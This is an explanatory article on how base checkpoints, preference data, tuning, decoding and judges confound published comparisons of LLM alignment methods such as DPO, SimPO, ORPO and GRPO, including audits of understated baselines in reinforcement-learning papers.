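# Separating alignment method gains from base model differences in published comparisons

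## What a published comparison of alignment methods measures

Alignment training turns a language model from a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and declines harmful requests. A typical research paper proposes a new alignment method, trains a model with it, and prints a table in which that model outscores models trained with older methods. The higher score may not be due to the method alone, because the models can also differ in their starting weights, their training data, how much effort went into tuning them, and how their answers were sampled and graded. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) observe in *RainbowPO* that papers proposing variants of one popular method all claim to beat the original, but use different base models, data, set-ups and metrics.

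### How the training methods work

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper, from OpenAI, introduced the InstructGPT models and a three-step recipe that later work still uses as its reference point.

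The first stage of the recipe was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate example answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. The last stage was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO shifted the model towards higher-scoring answers while limiting the size of each update.

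The reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The reinforcement learning step then maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, β times the distance between the current model and a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward odd text that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

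Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The penalized objective has a known best solution, in which the trained model $\pi$ equals the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes β times the log of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs only the model, the reference and the pairs:

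$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the log of the ratio for answer $y$, and training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. When training begins, the model $\pi_\theta$ is usually identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. The loss falls as the ratio for the preferred answer grows relative to the ratio for the rejected one. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly. The starting checkpoint therefore usually appears in the loss as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

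DPO has many descendants, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set the main ones side by side:

- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, to curb overfitting.
- KTO drops the pairs and learns from single answers with a good or bad label.
- SimPO drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and demands a minimum margin between the answers.
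- ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so that one training stage can do both jobs.

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace learned preferences with a check that the final answer matches the known one or that the program passes its tests. The best-known algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs an additional network, about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average reward as the estimate. Each answer's training signal is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. However, GRPO usually samples many more answers per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

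*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model, without SFT first. The reward combined a score for a correct answer with a score for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting model also matters in this kind of training. If every answer in a group fails the check, all the correctness rewards equal their average, so that part of the training signal is zero. The model therefore learns most from problems it already solves some of the time.

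### Three benchmarks

Answers in open-ended chat can't be checked exactly, so most comparisons of preference methods rely on a judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Three benchmarks are the most widely used, and papers from autumn 2026, such as *LSC-DPO*, still report results on them.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all of them. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the opponent scores exactly 50% against itself. Papers usually also report the length-controlled win rate, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced. It uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

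Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314 on a five-point scale, twice, swapping their order the second time. Version 2.0 has new prompts and newer judges, according to SourcePulse's software catalogue entry *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, so an "Arena-Hard score" reported without a version number is ambiguous.

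*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. In the usual protocol, an LLM judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
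| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Mean grade, 1 to 10 |

Benchmarks differ a good deal in how finely they separate models. Li and colleagues took 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, but MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. A tie on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

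### What goes into a score

Whatever the benchmark, one can write the number in the table as

$$S = f(c, d, m, t, g, j) + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is the starting checkpoint, $d$ the training data, $m$ the method, $t$ the tuning (learning rate, β, number of passes over the data), $g$ the decoding settings, $j$ the judge together with its prompts and opponent, and $\varepsilon$ the noise from random seeds and sampling. A paper that claims a better method is making a claim about $m$. Anything else on the list that differs between the compared models, and affects the score, is a confounder.

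Some of these terms are as large as the differences papers report between methods. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had two judges grade the same DPO model on MT-Bench. GPT-4 Turbo gave it 6.5 and GPT-4 gave it 7.7. Zhao and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 37.95% when they trained DPO for one pass over the data, and 43.65% with three passes and further tuning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, changing only the decoding, by taking the most common answer among many samples, raised AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%.

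The effects of the base model and the alignment method also don't simply add up. DPO uses the starting checkpoint as its reference model, so changing the checkpoint changes the training objective. It can also change the training data. In half of their experiments, Meng and colleagues had the starting checkpoint write five answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model picked the best and worst as the preference pair.

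### Gains, differences and averages

Suppose for the moment that data, tuning, decoding and judge are all fixed. Write $S(m,c)$ for the score of method $m$ from start $c$, and $S_0(c)$ for the score of the start before any alignment method touches it. Papers then tend to mix up three quantities:

- The gain over the start, $S(m,c) - S_0(c)$, is how far one method moved one checkpoint.
- The difference between methods from one start is $S(m_1,c) - S(m_2,c)$. The score of the start cancels out of it.
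- The average difference over many starts is the mean of that difference across checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_n$.

Final scores and gains can rank two methods in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, Paper A applies its method to a model that scores 30 and raises it to 42, while Paper B applies another method to a model that scores 12 and raises it to 30. Paper A reports the higher final score, but Paper B's method produces the larger gain, 18 points compared with 12. Paper A's 12-point lead in final score equals the 18 points by which its model started ahead, minus the 6 points by which its gain was smaller.

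| | From the start that scores 12 | From the start that scores 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | nobody ran it | 42 |
| Method B | 30 | nobody ran it |

Which method would win from a shared starting checkpoint depends on the scores missing from the empty cells. If B adds 18 points to any checkpoint, it would raise the stronger one to 48 and beat A. But if the stronger checkpoint already has most of what B teaches, B might add only 7 points and finish at 37, behind A. The published scores are consistent with both outcomes. They are also consistent with A winning from the stronger checkpoint and B from the weaker one, in which case the better method depends on the starting checkpoint.

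Meng and colleagues did fill in the cells, for DPO and SimPO among others, from four starts. Two were base models (Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) after SFT on public data; the other two were the ready-made "Instruct" versions that the models' developers had released. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with the gains and differences worked out from them in points:

| Start | Before | DPO | SimPO | DPO gain | SimPO gain | SimPO minus DPO |
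|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 5.3 |

SimPO improves on the starting model by an average of 15.7 points and leads DPO by an average of 5.0. An abstract could report either number as the improvement. Scores differ between starting models by much more than SimPO's lead over DPO. Llama-3-Instruct scores 26.0 with no further training, which is higher than either base model scores after SimPO. A comparison of DPO on Llama-3-Instruct with another paper's SimPO result on Llama-3-Base would put DPO ahead by 18 points, although SimPO beat DPO from all four starting models.

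The average of 5.0 covers only two model families at similar sizes. The Instruct rows used preference pairs generated by the checkpoints themselves, while the Base rows used an existing dataset, so the starting checkpoint and the training data changed together. The ranking of methods also differed between rows. On Arena-Hard, in the same experiments, IPO beat DPO when training started from Llama-3-Base but lost to it from the other three starting checkpoints.

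### Where the rival scores come from

The conclusions a table can support depend on where the older methods' numbers came from. The easiest approach is to copy them from earlier papers, or to rely on those papers for the ranking. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reran SimPO under its own set-up, which is good practice, but compared its method with the others only "indirectly", through SimPO's published experiments. The argument is that the new method beats the others because it beats SimPO, which beat them in the earlier experiments. This holds only if the earlier ranking also holds under the new set-up, and the new paper used a different preference dataset from the SimPO paper.

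The RainbowPO results show roughly how much copying a baseline score from another paper can affect a method's apparent lead. Zhao and colleagues' method brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 51.66% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 7.0 points above the 44.7% that Meng and colleagues published for SimPO from the same checkpoint. When Zhao and colleagues retrained and tuned SimPO themselves, it scored 48.40%, which cuts the lead to 3.3 points. The two papers also report different scores for the original checkpoint, 22.92% in one and 26.0% in the other, a gap about as large as the smaller lead.

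A second option is to re-evaluate the checkpoints that earlier researchers released. Every model then has the same decoding settings and the same judge, but differences in training remain. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) states that its DPO rows come from released checkpoints whose preference data may differ from the new method's, and it labels the result an "evaluation-matched comparison".

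Retraining every method side by side takes the most resources but controls the most variables. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) started its preference training from SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, following Meng and colleagues' setting. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) also gave all its baselines the same optimizer and learning rate. A shared learning rate may suit one loss but handicap another; Meng and colleagues tuned each baseline separately and reported its best result. They also started ORPO from the shared SFT checkpoint, although it can train without an SFT stage, and found that it scored better when started from the checkpoint.

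Even when methods are trained side by side, the training set-up can determine which one scores higher. After one pass over the data, RainbowPO led SimPO by a negligible margin, 48.08% to 47.96%. The 3.3-point lead appeared in the three-pass comparison, and SimPO gained little from the extra passes.

### Claims about systems and claims about methods

It is still fair to compare models that differ in pretraining, data and alignment method. Someone choosing a model wants to know which one answers better, and all three affect that. But such a comparison does not show how much any one of them contributed.

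A comparison between models with different base models can still be informative. In the headline result of Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tuned model was much smaller, so a stronger base model cannot explain the preference, which is due to the training as a whole. The result does not show how much the SFT examples, the reward model and PPO each contributed.

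*DeepSeekMath* shows the more common case, in which the new method starts from a stronger model. After GRPO, its 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 37.7% for InternLM2-Math 20B, the best rival open model in the table for reasoning without tools. The 14-point lead is a fair comparison of the two systems, and impressive for the model's size. But the model scored 46.8% before any reinforcement learning, so it already led by 9.1 points. The other 4.9 points came from GRPO together with its reward model and further training on about 144,000 questions. Showing that GRPO works better than PPO would require a PPO run from the same checkpoint, on the same questions, with comparable tuning.

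## The starting checkpoint and its baseline score

The starting checkpoint can distort a comparison of alignment methods in two ways. Researchers may start the methods from different checkpoints, so part of the winner's lead comes from a better start. They may also underestimate the starting checkpoint's score, which makes the gain from training look larger than it is. The best measurements of unequal starts come from preference optimization, while underestimated baselines have been found mainly in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

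### One-stage and two-stage methods

DPO normally starts from an SFT checkpoint. ORPO and a similar method, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), start from the base model and train in one stage, with an SFT term and a preference term in the loss:

$$\ell = -\log p(y_w) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the length-adjusted probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. Comparing the methods in their original form therefore gives DPO an extra stage of training.

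Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They noticed that ASFT's preference term simplifies to $-\log p(y_w) - \log(1 - p(y_l))$. The first half is the SFT loss, which ORPO's preference term also contains, so the separate SFT term looked redundant. They therefore split both methods into an SFT stage and a second stage that uses only the preference term.

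They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. For SFT they used only the preferred answers from those same pairs, so the extra stage brought in no new text. They tuned each version separately. From the base model they tried three learning rates between 6×10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, four values of λ between 0.1 and 1, and one or two passes over the data. The SFT checkpoint had already had one pass, and from there they tried three learning rates between 5×10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for one more. These are the best results, in percent:

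| Start | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT on preferred answers | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO with SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT with SFT term | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO with SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ASFT with SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 10.6 |
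| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

With each method in its original form, DPO beats ORPO by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. When both start from the SFT checkpoint and ORPO drops its SFT term, ORPO leads by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of either score. DPO stays 2.2 points ahead on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap.

ORPO's 9.3-point rise required both starting from the SFT checkpoint and dropping the SFT term from its loss. With the term still in the loss, ORPO scored slightly lower from the SFT checkpoint than from the base model. Dropping the term without adding an SFT stage also worked poorly. In a later experiment, the methods scored substantially lower from the raw base model than after SFT on even a small share of the data. The one-stage result may also be a little low, because ORPO's best learning rate and best λ from the base model were the highest values the researchers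 tried, and a wider search might have found better ones.

In Meng and colleagues' experiments, ORPO did benefit from starting with an SFT model. But their SFT stage used a second dataset, UltraChat, so ORPO had more data than it would have had starting from the base model. The extra data may explain the disagreement.

### Eight methods from one start

Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave ORPO and ASFT the coefficient β, which DPO has and these two lacked. Both methods score an answer by its log-odds, $s(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$, and β multiplies that score. For ORPO the preference term becomes

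$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

and β = 1 gives back the original. Tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, the win rate rose by 7.0 points for ORPO and by 43.4 for ASFT. A comparison that tuned β for DPO alone would have made both rivals look worse than they are.

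The researchers then compared eight methods from shared SFT checkpoints, which they had trained on about 208,000 UltraChat examples. Each method got at least six values of β, and most got three or four learning rates. SimPO was the main exception, with a single learning rate on the 8B model. The range of β had to differ between methods because the best value on the 8B model was 0.003 for DPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total, which helps explain why few papers tune their baselines this thoroughly.

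DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The paper classes the other four as pointwise, meaning that they raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. Cal-DPO is a mixed case, since its loss also contains a DPO-style term. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column averages each method's three best settings, to show whether its top score depends on one lucky setting.

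| Method | Type | 3B, best | 8B, best | 8B, mean of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT start | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | – |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
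| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

On the 3B model, the best method scores only 1.1 points higher than the worst. On the 8B model, the pairwise methods average 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest difference, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. The test treats each method's best score as fixed and does not account for variation between training runs. However, the same separation appeared on Mistral 7B.

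The order within the pairwise group means little. The four methods' best scores span 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.8, and ORPO falls from first to last when each method's best three settings are averaged. SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points here, compared with the 3.8 that Meng and colleagues reported from Llama-3-Base. The base model here is a newer version and the tuning was different, and either could explain the smaller lead.

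Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pairwise methods do better because pointwise training also adjusts the general score level of each prompt, which uses up capacity the model could have used to rank difficult pairs. If training raised the scores of all answers to one prompt by the same amount, a pointwise loss would usually change, but a pairwise loss would not, because the increase cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The gap should be widest on tasks of medium difficulty, because an easy task leaves capacity to spare and neither type does well on a very hard one.

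In tests of the idea on tiny networks with artificial data, all the methods were equally accurate when score levels did not differ between prompts. When they did differ, pairwise methods were more accurate at intermediate network sizes, but this advantage disappeared in larger networks. A more direct test on a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, used the scoring formula from a method called AlphaPO throughout and changed only the type of loss. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss.

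A shared SFT stage need not use much data. The researchers trained SFT checkpoints on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat and applied every method to each. With about 10% of the data, or about 21,000 examples, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. Below that, the amount of SFT affected the ranking. At 3%, DPO and IPO did best, and ASFT, the weakest method on the full data, beat both ORPO and SimPO. However, the settings came from the full-data experiments and might not suit checkpoints trained with so little SFT.

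### Different starts in reinforcement learning

The choice of starting checkpoint can matter even more in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *PRISM* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the language model Granite-3.3 8B, once from the base model and once after mid-training, an extra stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The run from the base model finished about 37 points lower in mathematics. By comparison, the GRPO stage in *DeepSeekMath* added 4.9 points on MATH.

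Part of this effect is predictable before training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, among checkpoints from early in pretraining, those with a higher pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. Publishing the starting checkpoint's pass@k would therefore help readers judge how much of a strong result was likely from the outset.

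The starting checkpoint also affected what kind of improvement they saw. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the model solved problems it had missed even in 32 attempts. After SFT, the same training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities just because they started from different checkpoints.

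### Starting scores that are too low

A gain can be misleading even when every method starts from the same weights. Suppose a base model solves 64% of problems but writes its final answer in a format the grading program can read only three times out of four. Its measured accuracy is 48%. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers the program can read, so the model quickly learns the format. If it learned nothing else, its score would still rise by 16 points.

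Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for such errors in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers. Their 2025 audit, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared each paper's score for its starting model with published scores for the same model. The published scores came either from the official releases of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, or from *Sober Reasoning*, a study that evaluated many models under one standard set-up. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was well below the published one. In several, the trained model scored below the published score for the untrained model.

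The auditors list ordinary causes: a prompt that does not ask for the expected format, a program that fails to find the answer, an unsuitable temperature, or a token limit that cuts answers short. Baobao Algorithm Notes reports in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* that in one of the seven papers, the untrained model could not follow the answer format required on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the more common format, it beat the trained model. Another paper ran its model at a temperature of 0, which Qwen's documentation advises against for that model.

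Some of the reference scores also had an advantage, because Qwen's official figures use a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples, while some of the trained models had to answer without any. Chandak and colleagues accept that this is not entirely fair. They argue, however, that worked examples take no effort to add, and that training should at least beat them if it improves reasoning.

The effect of a corrected baseline is easiest to follow for *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones, and reported a starting accuracy of about 49% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The audit used 64.3%, from *Sober Reasoning*, and two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8%. The table shows the gains that the audit quotes from the first version of *Spurious Rewards*, and what remains of them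 if the starting accuracy is 64.3% and the trained scores stay as published.

| Reward in training | Gain over the reported start | Gain over a start of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | about 14 points |
| Random | 21.4 points | about 6 points |
| Correct format only | 16.4 points | about 1 point |

Correcting the baseline lowers the gain in every row by about 15 points, so the differences between rewards stay the same. Training on correct answers beats training on random rewards by 7.4 points with either baseline. With the reported baseline, random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain from correct answers, which the paper describes as "nearly matching" it. That share falls to a little under half with the higher baseline.

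Weak baselines are common in other fields too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2024 review of machine learning for partial differential equations alongside the audit. The review found that 60 of the 76 papers claiming to beat standard numerical methods had underreported how well those methods perform.

### Would a better evaluation raise both scores?

The right-hand column of the table assumes that scores from two evaluations are comparable, because Chandak and colleagues took the starting score from one and the trained score from another. One reader objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to both scores, in which case the gain in the original paper would be correct. The reader also doubted the 64.3%, since Qwen's own report gives this model only 55.4%, even with four worked examples in the prompt. The auditors replied that the 55.4% is for the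 full MATH benchmark, not MATH-500.

The main objection is harder to answer from published numbers. For the model trained on random rewards, three of the four scores needed are known:

| | Start | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | about 49 | about 70 | 21.4 |
| Better evaluation | 64.3 | unknown | unknown |

If the unknown score is 85, the original gain stands. If it is still 70, about 6 points remain. A score in between seems most likely, because a model that has already learned the format benefits less from a better prompt or grading program. Settling the question requires evaluating both checkpoints with the same prompt, decoding settings and grading program.

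The auditors agreed that this would be the ideal check, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also accepted a milder reading of their audit, that the papers give too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions are false. They asked researchers to publish trained weights and every individual answer from the evaluation. With the answers alone, others could at least check the grading.

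The Spurious Rewards team, one of those criticized, did publish more. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team links to models and says that the results hold across several prompts. The team also found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text beat every established prompt they tried, including the one from *Sober Reasoning*. Changing the prompt without any training therefore raised the score nearly as much as training on random rewards did. This supports the auditors' argument that evaluation settings can produce gains of this size. It also means that 64.3% is not the model's only valid baseline, so a careful paper would test both checkpoints with several prompts.

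Broader re-evaluations suggest that better measurement often does not raise the baseline and trained models' scores equally. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) matched sampling budgets, prompts and dataset versions, and found that several widely cited gaps shrank substantially or disappeared. They warn that some of their comparisons with published scores also change the metric. They conclude that current measurements often overstate what reinforcement learning adds, not that it is ineffective.

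### The baseline rows a table needs

To credit a preference method with its gain, readers need three scores besides those of the finished models, all from the same evaluation:

| Baseline row | What the difference from the finished model measures |
|---|---|
| Untouched starting model | The effect of all the training together |
| The same model after SFT only | The effect of the preference or reinforcement learning stage |
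| The same model after SFT on the preferred answers alone | What the method adds beyond imitating good answers |

The mathematics experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues show why a results table should include the untouched model. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.9% before any training, 0.8% after SFT and 1.1% after DPO. Without the first score, the table would show a small improvement, even though training as a whole made the model worse on this test. According to the audit, reinforcement learning papers should also give the untouched model a suitable prompt, with worked examples if it needs them to follow the answer format.

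Leaving out the SFT row, by contrast, gives the later stage too much credit. Qwen2.5-14B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.4% to 32.8% after SFT and DPO. SFT accounts for 4.6 of those 13.4 points and DPO for the other 8.8. If preference training starts from a ready-made Instruct model, that model's score serves as the SFT row.

SFT on the preferred answers is an important baseline because a model might improve just by imitating them, without learning anything from the rejected answers. Imitation doesn't explain the gain in the Llama 3.1 8B experiment, where SFT alone reached 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO from that same checkpoint reached 23.4%. However, DPO trained for one more pass over the data. A stricter baseline would give SFT a second pass too, so that both models had trained on the preferred answers equally often.

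## Who wrote and labelled the training data

Two models that start from the same checkpoint can still learn from different preference pairs. If a paper introduces a new loss and also builds better pairs for it, but leaves the older methods on their original data, the loss gets credit for both changes. In several measured cases, the data mattered more than the loss.

### Making a preference set

To build a preference dataset, researchers choose the prompts, the models that write the answers, and the person or model that decides which answer is better. UltraFeedback, for example, collected answers from a pool of language models and scored them with GPT-4, which is in the same model family as the usual AlpacaEval judge.

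He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, varied these choices separately. They always trained with DPO from the same checkpoint, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the gains in average score over six benchmarks:

- Having a general language model score each answer separately, with a simple prompt, added 1.78 points.
- Choosing prompts on which different models' answers received similar scores added 1.07.
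- Pairing two good answers with a moderate gap in score, some of them written by the starting model itself, added 2.46.

Together the changes added 5.31 points with the same training method. He et al. also gave the same labelling model six different prompts, and the resulting DPO models averaged between 40.3 and 43.5. A paper that names its labelling model but not the prompt leaves out a choice that can shift the average by about three points.

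### New labels for the same answers

Meng and colleagues measured the effect of labels in a July 2024 update to their SimPO experiments. They had originally used a reward model called PairRM to choose preference pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers. For the update, they switched to a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and retrained every method. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty, and RRHF, CPO and SLiC-HF are losses that include an SFT term.

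| Method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | +6.9 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | +11.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | +9.6 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 | +6.6 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | +5.2 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | +1.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 33.9 | +7.0 |

The new labels raised SimPO's score by 9.0 points, about twice its 4.4-point lead over DPO on the old labels. SimPO beats DPO when both use the same labels, but DPO with the new labels beats SimPO with the old ones by 3.5 points. A paper that compared SimPO on the new labels with DPO on the old ones would report a lead of 13.4 points, of which the change of method explains only 4.4 to 5.5.

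Meng and colleagues also retuned SimPO, so the 9.0 points are not due to the labels alone. They raised β to 10 and the target margin to 3, far above the ranges they recommend elsewhere (2.0 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for the margin).

The SimPO paper concludes that differences between algorithms become less pronounced as the data improve, but its results only partly support this. SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 2.6 points to zero on the raw win rate and grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points on the length-controlled win rate, because SimPO's answers were shorter. Lower in the ranking, ORPO rose from eighth to fifth and KTO fell from fifth to a tie for seventh.

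### Varying one factor at a time

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic study. It started from Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned with SFT, and changed the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. The starting model averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on the average, in points |
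|---|---|---|
| Preference data, worst to best of 14 sets | DPO | 9.5 |
| DPO to PPO | Preference data | +0.7 over five sets, +1.2 on UltraFeedback |
| Reward model, 13B to 70B | PPO, UltraFeedback | +0.6 |
| More mathematics and coding prompts | PPO, reward model | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The choice between sensible datasets matters less than the 9.5-point range suggests. The worst dataset came from votes on Chatbot Arena, and training on it cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the range is 4.8 points. The datasets compared also ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs.

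A comparison within UltraFeedback avoids both problems. Its labels can come from a single overall score for each answer or from the mean of separate scores for different qualities. Switching to the mean raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain equal to PPO's average lead over DPO.

Averages also hide large effects on single skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Training on prompts from GSM8K's training set, with a 70B reward model, raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. Someone who saw only the final score could credit PPO with the benefit of well-matched prompts, just as benchmark questions in the pretraining data could inflate a base model's score.

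Later work confirmed that data matter and showed that how much they help depends on the model. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO on five open preference sets, using identical settings. TuluDPO performed best on both models, but the gap between the best and worst sets was 3.8 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. A set containing only coding problems added 0.1 points to Llama's average and 1.6 to Qwen's. The labels were also noisy, and in four of the five sets only 70% to 80% of them matched an independent reward model's rankings.

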